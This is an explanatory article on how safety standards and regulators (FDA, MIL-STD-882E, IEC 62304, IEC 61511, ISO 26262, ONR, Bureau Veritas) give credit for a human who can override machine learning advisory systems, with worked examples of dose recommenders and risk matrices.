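# Safety certification of machine learning advisory systems that human operators may override

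## What is an advisory system, and what does certifying one involve?

An advisory system is software that gives a person information or a recommendation but does not carry out the action. Hospitals use such systems to suggest a drug dose or a diagnosis, and pilots and air traffic controllers use them to choose a flight level or keep two aircraft apart. The person can reject or change a recommendation before it takes effect (an override), so safety standards often set less demanding requirements for the software. Most of those standards date from when engineers wrote the software's rules by hand. A growing number of products are learned advisers, whose recommendations come from a model trained on data, and it is unclear how much of the older reasoning applies to them.

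### One monitor, three versions

An advisory system gives people information or recommendations and leaves them to decide what to do. In intensive care, for example, a simple bedside monitor only displays the patient's blood pressure. A more elaborate one recommends a dose, such as 250 ml of intravenous fluid now, and a nurse or doctor decides whether to give it. Both are advisory systems. A fully automatic version, which speeds up the infusion pump when the pressure falls, is not advisory even with a clinician standing beside it, because the treatment goes ahead unless someone intervenes.

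Dose recommenders of this kind are on the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised one from Edwards Lifesciences in November 2020, and in the Federal Register (2024) it added the device type to its regulations as the "adjunctive open loop fluid therapy recommender". The software analyses cardiovascular vital signs and predicts how a patient will respond to fluid. "Open loop" means that a person has to turn the recommendation into treatment. "Adjunctive" means that the clinician should weigh it alongside other vital signs and patient information; the FDA does not intend the device to direct therapy independently. The FDA's online *Product Classification* database describes the product as software shipped on a patient monitor, so one device can both display vital signs and recommend treatment.

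The FDA has separate guidance for the automatic version, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). It covers systems such as those that adjust fluid or drug infusion rates in response to measured blood pressure. The agency expects these systems to make treatment more consistent and timely, but it also identifies hazards that automation can create: flaws in the algorithm, a lack of transparency about what the device is doing, and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. The guidance gives no specific recommendations on machine learning, and the FDA instead asks makers of learned controllers to discuss their plans with the agency.

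A wrong dose does the same damage whoever sets it. The versions differ in how many steps lie between an error and the patient, and in who can interrupt them. Even the plain display can contribute to harm. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device regulation, points out that wrong information harms nobody directly but can be one of the causes that lead to a hazard. For example, a falsely low reading injures a patient only if somebody acts on it.

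An advisory system can take over part of the work of deciding, even when a person makes the final decision. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, examined the AI Clinician, a research prototype from Imperial College London for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It reads 48 features from the electronic patient record and recommends dose ranges for fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for each four-hour window. Its developers trained it on past patients' records using reinforcement learning, in which software learns which choices lead to good outcomes, in this case survival. When Habli and colleagues wrote, the developers were still evaluating the system without following its advice. A clinician would make the final decision, but would already have handed over the interpretation of the data to the system,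 and Habli and colleagues regard that interpretation as an important part of deciding.

### From a hazard to a requirement on software

Safety engineers in different industries share most of their vocabulary. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, uses the word "mishap" for the harmful event. A failure mode is a particular way a system can go wrong, and several failure modes can cause the same hazard. For example, the FDA's 2014 guidance on infusion pumps lists uncontrolled drug flow as a hazard. A broken valve can cause it, as can placing the pump much higher than the point where the drug enters the body.

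A system can fail even when its code works as the programmers intended. The AI Clinician uses only data from the electronic record, and hospitals cannot record some fluid losses electronically. Habli and colleagues note that the software might therefore suggest more fluid when a clinician can see that the patient already has too much.

Severity is how bad the mishap would be, probability is how likely it is, and risk combines the two. The Department of Defense grades severity from Negligible (an injury that costs no working day, or a loss under $100,000) to Catastrophic (death, permanent total disability, or a loss of $10 million or more). Its probability levels run from Frequent down to Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. Engineers then read the risk off a matrix:

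| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A further level, Eliminated, applies only when the hazard is no longer present, and the department does not allow anyone to claim it because of training, warnings or protective equipment. Scilife, a vendor of quality-management software, defines residual risk in its glossary of medical terms as the risk that remains after controls are in place. In US defence programmes, a designated authority must accept this risk before people are exposed to the hazard, and a representative of the users must formally concur if the risk is Serious or High.

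Failure probabilities suit hardware such as valves better than software, because a faulty instruction fails every time the same circumstances recur. Standards therefore assign software an assurance level, which sets how rigorously developers must build and check it, given the harm it could cause. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, explains that in aircraft the level depends on the severity of losing a function and on any protection the system's architecture provides. Credit for the human is the reduction in required rigour or claimed risk that a standard allows because a person can intervene.

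For the fluid recommender, the harm is fluid overload. In the Federal Register order, the FDA traces it to over-reliance on a recommendation distorted by a software error or by wrong input from a sensor or user. If the developers rated the severity Critical and the probability Occasional, the risk would be Serious under the defence matrix. The FDA requires safeguards that reduce the possibility of overload, so the developers write a testable requirement, for instance that the software shall stop recommending fluid once a patient has received a set volume within a set number of hours. The rating and the rule are illustrations, not Edwards Lifesciences' own. Testers then confirm that the software meets the requirement. If the control lowers the probability to Remote, the residual risk is Medium, and part of it comes from fluid that staff gave but never entered. The label must describe the safeguards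 and their limitations.

### Four things that people call certification

In the strict sense, certification is a statement about conformity with a standard. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines it as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO publishes standards but does not issue certificates. Many of its standards govern how a company works. The medical standard ISO 14971, for example, sets out a process for identifying hazards, estimating and controlling the risks, and monitoring whether the controls are effective (ISO, 2019). Gaia-X's *Attestation*, an entry in a European data-infrastructure glossary, reproduces the ISO/IEC definition, under which a certificate of conformity gives assurance that the maker has met the stated requirements but is not in itself a legal guarantee.

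A regulator's approval is a legal act that covers a particular device for a particular use. When the FDA classified the fluid recommender, it found that a list of special controls, on top of its general rules, would give "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness". Other companies can now seek clearance by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to it. Regulators also get involved at different stages of development. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the US aviation regulator generally gets involved early, while the US road safety regulator more often does so near the end.

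A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In the FDA's pump guidance, it has three elements: a claim (the pump does not over-deliver), evidence (test data, analysis, expert opinion), and an argument that connects them. Accepting a safety case involves judging its reasoning, so a reviewer can reject it even if every test passed. Safety cases often form part of an application for approval, and the FDA recommends that pump makers include one in theirs.

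A legal exemption lets a maker sell software without any outside check, though some people mistake it for a kind of certification. A legislature can exempt a class of software from the regulator's oversight, as US law does with some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The maker can then describe the product as compliant.

Some technical writing, like marketing, uses "certification" loosely. Delseny and colleagues, for example, state that they use the term in a broad sense that need not involve an external authority. When someone describes an advisory system as certified, it is therefore useful to ask who examined what, and against which requirements.

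### Written rules and learned models

The traditional treatment of septic shock, as Habli and colleagues describe it, can be programmed as a handful of conditions. Doctors aimed for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, gave fluid until it brought no further improvement (usually at least 30 ml per kilogram of body weight), and started vasopressors if the shock persisted. An assessor can find the line of code containing the number 65, trace it to a written requirement, ask a doctor whether the requirement is right, and test the program at 64 and 66.

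A learned model has no such line. In supervised learning, which Delseny and colleagues analyse, developers collect examples (xᵢ, uᵢ), where xᵢ is an input, such as a set of vital signs, and uᵢ is the corresponding answer. They choose a family of functions h_θ, where θ denotes the model's adjustable numbers. A training procedure written by engineers then searches for values of θ that bring h_θ(xᵢ) close to uᵢ across the examples, so the data determine the values it finds. No single number in θ represents a blood pressure target. The AI Clinician, which learned by reinforcement from outcomes, has no specific target.

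Delseny and colleagues separate three errors that this process introduces. Approximation error occurs when the chosen family contains no function that matches the true relationship. Estimation error occurs because the training data are only a sample of the situations that could arise in use, so the function that fits them best may not be the best overall. Optimisation error occurs when the search ends at a θ that is not the best available. A code review would not find these errors, because they are not bugs in the code.

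Similar inputs can also give different outputs. This is true of written rules as well, since a threshold at 65 separates two nearly identical patients, but an engineer chose that threshold and a tester knows where to look. In a learned model, the jumps arise from training, so a tester may not know where they are. The AI Clinician's advice can also change abruptly because its mathematical model ignores previous states of the system when it makes a decision. Habli and colleagues warn that it could recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose, against usual clinical practice. A model that has stopped learning will normally return the same output for the same input. The chance that makes learned algorithms "fundamentally stochastic", as Delseny and colleagues call them, enters earlier, through the sample of data and the training run.

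This makes certification difficult in practice, because the established software standards for aircraft, cars and railways rely on written requirements and on tests that verify them. In a 2021 white paper, Delseny and colleagues judged that these standards did not consider activities such as collecting and labelling data or training a model, and that their objectives were therefore not sufficient for learned systems. They covered only supervised models that finish learning before they enter service, which they thought was a reasonable first step. The AI Clinician is outside that scope because it uses reinforcement learning.

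### The three assumptions

The lighter treatment of advisory systems rests on three assumptions:

1. The person can override the advice.
2. The advice is bounded: it stays within a set of outputs, or a range of situations, that someone has shown to be acceptable.
3. The hazards can be listed before the system enters service.

If an assessor accepts that the operator can catch the software's errors, harm requires both a software error and the operator's failure to catch it. The estimated risk therefore falls, and the required rigour may fall too, but the assessor now has to know something about the operator. Habli and colleagues describe a dilemma in which clinicians either take the time to form their own opinion, so the software adds little, or accept its advice blindly. In both cases, they argue, nobody can assure the software in isolation, because the system under assessment includes the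 clinician. Industries disagree about how much credit to give the operator. The National Academies observe that learned software that advises a responsible practitioner is now common in medical imaging and diagnosis. They add that this is generally inconsistent with many other safety-critical fields, where makers should assure compliance without human intervention and demonstrate it before deployment.

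Boundedness matters because nobody can test a system on every patient or in every part of the sky. If the maker can show that all recommendations fall within a known set, the assessor can examine that set. Habli and colleagues note that developers of pumps and pacemakers have so far defined critical functions tightly to keep behaviour predictable. For the fluid recommender, the FDA wants a description of the expected recommendation across patient conditions and environments, and tests of its consistency over the expected range of data sources and quality. A bound can apply to outputs, such as a maximum dose, or to situations, such as adults in intensive care, and the assessor needs to know which kind the maker is claiming.

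Hazard enumeration, the systematic listing of hazards and their causes, comes near the start of the process. Nearly all later steps depend on this list, so a hazard missing from it receives no severity rating, control or test. For infusion pumps, the FDA supplies a starting list, with example causes under eight headings from electrical faults to user error, and tells makers to look for other hazards specific to their design. It also recommends a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete, often called a confidence case. Pump makers have also had help from a project hosted by the University of Pennsylvania to identify hazards, causes and controls common to all types of medical infusion pump. FDA researchers began the project after extensive evidence of safety problems.

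The assumptions also depend on one another. Developers forbid outputs that would lead to a listed hazard, and they base the user's warnings and training on the same list. If they have missed a hazard, the bound may allow outputs that lead to it, and the clinician meant to catch the error may not know about the hazard.

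## How do engineering standards count a human who can override?

Engineering standards have several ways of lowering the requirements on software when a person can intervene. US defence programmes grade software by how much control it has, so software that only informs an operator usually needs less checking. Makers of medical software may count safeguards outside the software, including clinical procedures. The defence and medical rules set no figure for human performance, but chemical companies conventionally assume that a trained operator fails to deal with one alarm in ten, and car makers estimate the share of drivers who could avoid harm.

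### Control categories in US defence programmes

Because failure probabilities suit software poorly, US defence engineers grade it in another way. Under *MIL-STD-882E*, as LDRA, a vendor of software-testing tools, explains, they combine the severity of the mishap with the degree of control that the software has over the hardware. Tran, Tran and Tran (2022), in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, call this a unique feature of the standard. A briefing published by NDIA, the US defence industry's association, lists the five control categories. In outline, they are:

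1. Autonomous: the software controls hazardous equipment, and nobody can detect a fault and intervene in time.
2. Semi-autonomous: the software controls the equipment, but an independent safety mechanism has time to intervene. The category also includes displays that call for immediate action by the operator.
3. Redundant fault tolerant: the software issues a command that a person or another device must complete, or it supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions. Several independent safeguards cover each hazardous condition.
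4. Influential: the software supplies safety-related information that an operator uses in making decisions, but the operator does not have to act on it to avoid a mishap.
5. No safety impact: the software neither controls hazardous equipment nor supplies safety-significant information.

Category and severity together give the software criticality index, on which 1 is the most demanding level:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
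|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the "level of rigor", the minimum work that developers must do. At index 1 they analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they may leave out the code analysis, and at index 3 they may also leave out the design analysis. Index 4 needs only safety-specific testing, and index 5 needs no safety work once a safety engineer has confirmed the rating. If developers skip required work, the programme must record the gap as a risk, from High at index 1 down to Low at index 4. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), from the US services' software safety authorities (JS-SSA),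 explains how to carry out the tasks.

For a hazard that could kill, reclassifying software from semi-autonomous to influential removes two kinds of analysis. Little of that analysis would reveal what a machine learning adviser has learned from its data, so testing has to provide most of the safety evidence in either category.

A person can correct an error only if there is time to notice it, check it and act. Suppose a monitor displays a patient's blood pressure, and the nurse has one minute to start a drug when it falls. If the display freezes, the patient may come to harm before anyone realises. The monitor belongs in the semi-autonomous category, even though it commands nothing, because a fault or delay in the display would let the mishap happen. If the nurse had an hour and a second source for the reading, the same display might count as influential. A copy of the category definitions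 hosted by NDIA includes a similar condition for redundant fault-tolerant software, whose safeguards must be able to respond within any time-critical period.

The definition of influential software in *MIL-STD-882E* uses the term "safety-related", which the standard applies only to Marginal and Negligible mishaps. Information that bears on a Critical or Catastrophic mishap is "safety-critical", the term used in the redundant fault-tolerant category. Read literally, these definitions mean that software giving advice that could kill someone can never be classed as influential. Yet the matrix has a cell for influential software with a Catastrophic mishap, so the standard seems to allow the combination. Developers therefore have some room to choose between the two categories, and for a Catastrophic hazard, choosing influential over redundant fault-tolerant moves the index from 2 to 3.

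The allowance for human override also conflicts somewhat with the standard's ranking of safety measures. The ranking puts eliminating the hazard through design first, and puts warning devices, procedures and training last because they are the least effective. An operator's ability to reject bad advice depends largely on training and procedure, so a programme can do less work on the software while relying on one of the weakest safeguards in the ranking.

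The current edition appears to be *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), prepared by the Air Force. A Department of Defense briefing, *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), links that change to a plan for reducing civilian harm and reports that a technical group had identified 62 gaps in the standard. In October 2024 the department was still deciding whether to revise the standard or adopt ones written outside government, and a new edition, 882F, needed approval from the Defense Standardization Council. The department does not appear to have published a new edition since. An engineering paper, *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), still treats 882E as the requirement to meet. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) outlines work at the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command on adapting risk management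 to AI.

### Safety classes for medical software

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, in 2006 and amended it in 2015. The IEC has long been preparing a second edition that may change the software safety classes, so manufacturers should check that edition's status before relying on the 2015 rules.

Under those rules, the manufacturer assumes that the probability of software failure is 1. This resembles a convention in defence work, where, according to the NDIA briefing, analysts conservatively set the probability of software errors to 1 in a fault tree when they have no evidence for a lower figure. The software is class A if its failure could not contribute to a hazardous situation, or if the risk would be acceptable after counting any risk controls outside the software. Otherwise, it is class B if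 the worst possible injury is non-serious, and class C if the failure could lead to serious injury or death.

A human check can count as a control because the standard recognizes controls "outside the software". In the 2006 text, only a hardware control could lower the class. The 2015 amendment widened the rule, and a note lists health care procedures as an example, along with hardware and independent software. A hospital rule that a second nurse must recalculate each dose could therefore count, though a general hope that somebody will notice a mistake is much harder to present as a control.

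The class greatly affects how much work the manufacturer must do. For class A software, the manufacturer writes requirements, tests the complete system and controls its release. Class B adds an architectural design, verification of each software unit and integration testing. Class C adds a detailed design for every unit.

The amended rule can also lower software by two classes at once. Suppose that a fatal overdose is possible and the hospital introduces the second-nurse check. The check makes the overdose less likely but no less severe. If the manufacturer judges the remaining risk acceptable, the software moves from class C to class A. Otherwise it stays in class C. Class B is available only if a control limits the injury itself, such as a pump that physically cannot deliver a dangerous amount.

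IEC 62304 does not specify how reliable the second nurse must be. The manufacturer decides what risk is acceptable through its ISO 14971 risk management process, which also requires it to verify that the control is effective.

### One dose adviser, with and without the clinician

For example, both standards could plausibly apply to a machine learning system that recommends vasopressor doses in a military field hospital. The system's worst error is a tenfold overdose, which could kill the patient. The ratings here are illustrative and do not come from any manufacturer.

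In the version with credit for the human, the nurse sets the pump by hand, knows the usual dose range and has several minutes to think. The developers classify the software as influential, which at Catastrophic severity gives it a criticality index of 3. For the IEC 62304 classification, the manufacturer takes into account that the hospital requires a second nurse to recalculate the dose, judges the remaining risk acceptable and assigns class A.

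If the analysis gives no credit for the nurse's ability to override, it assumes the nurse enters whatever appears on the screen, so a recommendation works like a command. The software is semi-autonomous if the pump has an independent limit and autonomous if there is no other safeguard. Either category gives an index of 1. Without an effective control outside the software, the IEC 62304 class is C.

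| | Human credited | Human not credited |
|---|---|---|
| Defence control category | 4 (influential) | 1 or 2 |
| Software criticality index | 3 | 1 |
| Developers' analysis | Requirements and architecture | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| IEC 62304 class | A | C |

The software is the same in both columns, but changing the assumption about the nurses lowers its IEC 62304 safety class from C, the highest, to A, the lowest.

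An assessor could reasonably object to the lenient ratings. Influential software is not supposed to require operator action to prevent a mishap, but a nurse who receives a tenfold recommendation must refuse it to prevent one. The literal reading of "safety-critical" also supports a stricter rating. It would put the adviser in the redundant fault-tolerant category, with an index of 2, but only if the hospital had several independent safeguards against an overdose. The class A rating seems even harder to defend because it depends on one manual check, which nurses may do less carefully once they are used to the adviser being right.

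### An operator's response to an alarm

The process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, have a more explicit rule. Their main standard for automatic safety systems is IEC 61511 (2016, amended 2017), which applies the general principles of IEC 61508, the parent standard for electronic safety systems, to process plants. Engineers usually combine it with layer of protection analysis, in which they list the independent safeguards between a fault and an accident and give each one a probability of failing when needed. They usually give a trained operator's response to an alarm a failure probability of 0.1.

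Suppose a faulty controller would overfill a tank once every ten years on average. If the alarm and the operator's response to it together fail one time in ten, the expected frequency falls to once in a hundred years.

Analysts give credit for an operator's response to an alarm only under certain conditions. The alarm must not depend on the equipment whose fault started the problem. Someone must be present, with enough time to notice the alarm, understand it and finish the action. Practitioners often treat ten minutes as the minimum for a simple, well-documented action, and want considerably longer if the operator must first work out what is wrong. The company must write the response down, train people in it and test the alarm regularly. But analysts usually take the operator's probability of failure, 0.1, from published tables, and seldom measure how often their own operators succeed.

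IEC 61511 also bars a company from crediting the ordinary control system, including alarms that run through it, with reducing risk by more than a factor of ten. A company that claims more must meet the requirements for a rated safety function. The lowest rating, safety integrity level (SIL) 1, covers risk reduction by a factor of between 10 and 100, so the usual credit for a person only reaches the bottom of that range.

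The tenfold credit does not transfer easily to an advisory system. In the tank example, a separate sensor alerts the operator to the problem, and doing nothing is plainly dangerous. When a learned adviser recommends the wrong dose, the recommendation is itself the fault. It normally looks like any other recommendation, and the clinician may have no alarm or separate sensor. A hospital could add an equivalent, such as an independent dose calculator that flags large differences, but the credit would then depend on that calculator and on how staff respond to it.

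### Drivers who can avoid harm

By contrast, ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018), the functional safety standard for road vehicles, directly grades people's ability to avoid harm, which it calls controllability. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) explains that each hazard receives an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets the required rigour from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers determine the level from three ratings: the severity of the harm, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter, and controllability.

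Controllability is an estimate of what share of drivers, or other people on the road, could act in time to avoid the harm. Class C1 means that at least 99% could usually do so, C2 means at least 90%, and C3 means fewer than 90%. For a failure that could kill someone in everyday driving, a C3 rating leads to ASIL D, C2 to ASIL C, and C1 to ASIL B.

Under the standard's guidance, a test in which 20 drivers face the failure and all 20 cope can support a C2 rating. This result shows with 95% confidence that at least 85% of drivers could cope, slightly below the 90% in the definition. If only 86% could cope, 20 successes in a row would still occur about one time in 20. Showing 99% with the same confidence would take 299 drivers without a failure, so engineers normally justify a C1 rating by argument.

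Even this method can miss harm that develops as people come to rely on an advisory system. Salay and colleagues point out that the first edition of the standard defines hazards in terms of malfunction, and they recommend a broader definition that includes harm from interactions between the driver and the system. A driver who overestimates an assistance system may stop monitoring the steering, and long use of automation can reduce the driver's skill, so safety can get worse without any malfunction or misuse. A test of 20 attentive drivers in their first hour with a system would not reveal how the same people respond after a year.

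### Do integrity levels suit learned software?

All of these methods move software up or down a scale, which helps only if each level corresponds to work that makes the software safer. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) argue that this condition does not hold for machine learning.

Adler and Klaes start from the usual procedure under standards such as IEC 61508, in which engineers derive a safety integrity level (SIL) from the risk, then use tables to find which development measures to apply at that level. The standards could add tables for collecting data and training models. For the level to keep its meaning, the new measures would have to be as effective for learned software as the old ones are for programmed software. Adler and Klaes see no way to check this, because the standards never state how effective the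 software measures should be. The standards give target failure probabilities for each SIL, but engineers apply these only to random hardware faults and treat all software faults as systematic.

They then compare the targets with models' actual error rates. A SIL 4 function should fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. They say that in common classification tasks, models err between once in ten and once in a thousand cases, even after developers have applied many of the usual precautions. If an operator were credited with catching nine errors in ten, the range would improve to between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand, which reaches the edge of SIL 4 only in the best case.

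Adler and Klaes therefore propose replacing the fixed tables with an assurance case (the broader term for a safety case) when a system uses AI. The developers would choose measures for the particular system and argue, with evidence, that those measures are sufficient. They would have to state assumptions that are implicit in a table, for example that workers wear clothing an infrared camera can see through.

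Some replies to this argument rebut its numbers better than the rest of it. A SIL applies to a whole safety function, not to the model alone, and many misclassifications are harmless. Salay and colleagues had already suggested that developers could keep the automotive levels (ASILs) by running several recognisers trained on different data and treating disagreement as a warning, or by restricting the model to actions known to be safe. They also argued that a learned component fails in the same way as most software, by giving a wrong output for some input, so existing failure analysis still applies. But they accepted that at high ASILs, better training data alone was unlikely to reduce the error rate enough.

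The complaint about effectiveness seems harder to answer, and it is not specific to AI. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a research report written for the UK's nuclear safety regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), also found little theory connecting the techniques in existing standards to the reliability of the finished system. For conventional software, experts on standards committees could at least rely on long experience of similar systems. They have much less experience of machine learning systems, so a new table for AI would be based on weaker judgement than the old tables were.

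### How newer guidance on AI treats advice

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI, sorts each application by usage level, meaning the role the AI plays. Levels A1 and A2 cover AI inside a safety-related system, which can make decisions automatically at A1 but not at A2. The B levels cover AI used as a development tool. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often a safety system has to act. Level D covers AI that developers have separated from the safety function well enough that it has no effect on it.

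Advice could fall under usage level A2 or C. A learned alarm that forms part of a plant's protection would probably be A2. A production adviser whose poor suggestions made emergency shutdowns more frequent would look more like C. Besides the usage level, developers judge whether existing safety standards can cover the AI technology, whether additional methods can fill the gaps, or whether no adequate methods are known. A model that nobody can adequately assess remains a problem even if it only advises. The report contains guidance and no requirements, and it gives no numerical credit for a person.

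ISO and the IEC have been developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to turn this guidance into requirements. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) lists it among emerging standards and notes that an annex covers qualifying AI tools. The paper studies AI that helps safety engineers find hazards, which is a kind of advisory system. Siddique argues that qualifying the tool leaves out its effect on the person who reviews its output. He estimates that engineers may spend 60 to 70% of their effort checking what the AI found and only the rest looking for what it missed. Whatever the exact split, the concern applies to any rule that assesses the software but assumes a competent reviewer.

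Classification societies set technical rules for ships. One of them, Bureau Veritas, published *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (NI692) in October 2025. The guidelines exclude language models. They define five degrees of automation, from A0, where the learned system takes no action and people control all operations, to A4, full automation. At A1, the system only supplies analyses, forecasts or recommendations. The guidelines also define four degrees of human oversight, from a person involved in every decision to a person who intervenes only after an incident. Shipowners and suppliers are supposed to choose compatible degrees of automation and oversight for each task and record them.

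The guidance does not reduce the work for advisory systems, and its list of 18 documentation items is the same at every degree of automation. Operators should be able to halt, shut down or override the system at any time. The guidance also suggests measures against overconfidence: training on the system's limits, warnings for high-risk decisions, a second person to check critical outputs, and monitoring of how much operators rely on the system.

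An assessor following the guidance could easily test the wrong thing. In one example, testers check controllability by simulating tasks and interrupting the system when a script tells them to. The controls must respond within one second, and they take 0.78 seconds on average and succeed every time. This test shows that the override button works, but not whether an operator without a script would recognise a bad recommendation and press it. Another example gives maintenance recommendations the oversight degree for intervention after an incident, even though the operator is supposed to verify each recommendation and adjust the schedule. If the scale is applied this unevenly in its own guidance, its users are likely to apply it unevenly too.

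UK nuclear regulation gives human operators less credit. Under ONR's safety assessment principles, designers should minimise dependence on human action to keep a plant safe or to recover it. For fast-acting faults, the protection should need no human intervention for 30 minutes. Where a safety case relies on people, the principles call for an analysis of their reliability, ideally using data from experience. According to the 2021 research report, the principles are still broadly sound for AI, but such data may hardly exist for people working with learned systems, and the 30-minute rule may no longer be a reasonable assumption.

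The report's authors sketched a scale of "assurance challenge", which they labelled as illustrative only:

| Safety criticality | Advice | Advice and supervised action | Full automation of part of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| High | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Advice gets the lowest rating in each row, one level below supervised action, but an advisory system for a highly critical task is still at level 3, above the bottom of the scale. In the paper's example, an alarm system that detects possible faults in a reactor core is rated as just as challenging as full automation of a low-criticality task, such as an exploratory rover. The scheme seems a sensible way to give limited credit for having a person in charge.

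The table compares the credit available under each document and the evidence about people that goes with it.

| Document | What earns credit | How much | Proof of human performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MIL-STD-882E* | The software only informs, and the operator has time | Index 1 to index 3 for a Catastrophic hazard | No success rate; developers justify the category |
| IEC 62304 | A control outside the software, such as a clinical procedure | Up to a drop from class C to class A | Verification that the control is effective; no set figure |
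| IEC 61511 practice | A trained response to an independent alarm | Usually a factor of 10 | Enough time, a written response, training and alarm tests; rarely a measured success rate |
| ISO 26262 | Drivers or others can avoid the harm | ASIL D to ASIL B between C3 and C1, for the worst hazards | Argument or tests, for example 20 successes from 20 drivers for C2 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | The AI cannot make automatic decisions | A different usage level; no number | None set |
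| Bureau Veritas | Nothing; users record the degree of oversight | No reduction in documentation | Tests of the override controls, operator training, monitoring of reliance |
| ONR research report | The AI advises and does not act | One level below supervised action (illustrative) | Human reliability analysis under the existing principles |

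## When does medical advice software need a regulator's approval?

In the United States, software that advises clinicians needs no FDA approval if it meets four legal criteria. The most demanding requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. This exemption removes the software from device regulation, whereas engineering standards only reduce the required work. European law has no equivalent exemption. Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device there, and an outside body usually has to assess it.

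### Competent human intervention

The American exemption goes back to a draft policy that the FDA published in September 1987. According to *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*, the draft exempted four groups of software from registration, listing and premarket notification (the filing a maker submits before selling a device): general-purpose products, software that practitioners made for their own practice, software for teaching and non-clinical research, and software that left an opportunity for "competent human intervention".

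In the second draft of its software policy, in 1989, the FDA proposed not to actively regulate software "intended to involve competent human intervention before any impact on human health occurs", such as software whose output a doctor could check and interpret using clinical judgment. The policy did not cover accessories to devices that the agency had already classified.

The FDA soon had trouble applying this test. Its *Medical Devices; Medical Software Devices; Notice of Public Workshop* (1996), which announced a workshop held with the National Library of Medicine, describes two problems. Some manufacturers had sold accessories to classified devices without a premarket filing, probably because they misunderstood the draft. Long before machine learning advisers were common in medicine, software had also become so complex that the agency found it increasingly difficult to decide when practitioners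 understood it well enough to notice significant errors.

The FDA officially withdrew its draft software policy in January 2005. In the preamble to a later rule, *Medical Devices; Medical Device Data Systems* (2011), the agency explained that computer products had become too numerous and varied for a single software policy, and that regulation should depend mainly on the risk to the patient if the device failed to perform as specified.

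Congress then put a version of the old idea into law in the 21st Century Cures Act of 13 December 2016 (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software* web page, 2026). The Act excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The test is now whether clinicians can review the basis for the advice, rather than only whether they have an opportunity to intervene, as in the 1980s drafts. The FDA at first read this strictly, and in its December 2017 draft guidance it expected users to be able to reach the same recommendation on their own. It issued a new draft in 2019 and a final version in 2022, which it revised twice in January 2026.

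### The four criteria

The exclusion is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. To qualify, a software function must meet all four criteria:

1. Inputs: it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that measures the body.
2. Medical information: it displays, analyses or prints information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
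3. Recommendations: it supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Independent review: it enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), is not binding, and a maker may use another approach that satisfies the law. The criteria apply to each function separately, so one product can contain both regulated and unregulated advice. A function outside the legal definition of a device is exempt from duties that apply to even the lowest-risk devices, such as reporting adverse events. The health secretary can bring a function back under regulation, after notice and public comment, if the secretary finds it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

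The input criterion excludes many machine learning advisers. Software that reads a CT scan is a device, but software that reads the radiologist's written report may not be. A single laboratory glucose result is medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA accepts that a continuum exists between one sample and continuous sampling, and it counts both hourly pulse oximetry and five successive intervals between heartbeats as patterns. This criterion has little to do with override, since a doctor can reject advice based on a scan as easily as advice based on a written report.

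The medical information criterion covers the facts that clinicians use in caring for a patient, such as symptoms, test results and discharge summaries. Their relevance to care must be supported by "well-understood and accepted sources", which include peer-reviewed literature, clinical guidelines and textbooks. Developers often train a model on hundreds of items from each patient's record because it may find connections that nobody has noticed. If the model relies on an item whose relevance appears only in its training data, the maker will find it hard to argue that the relevance is well understood.

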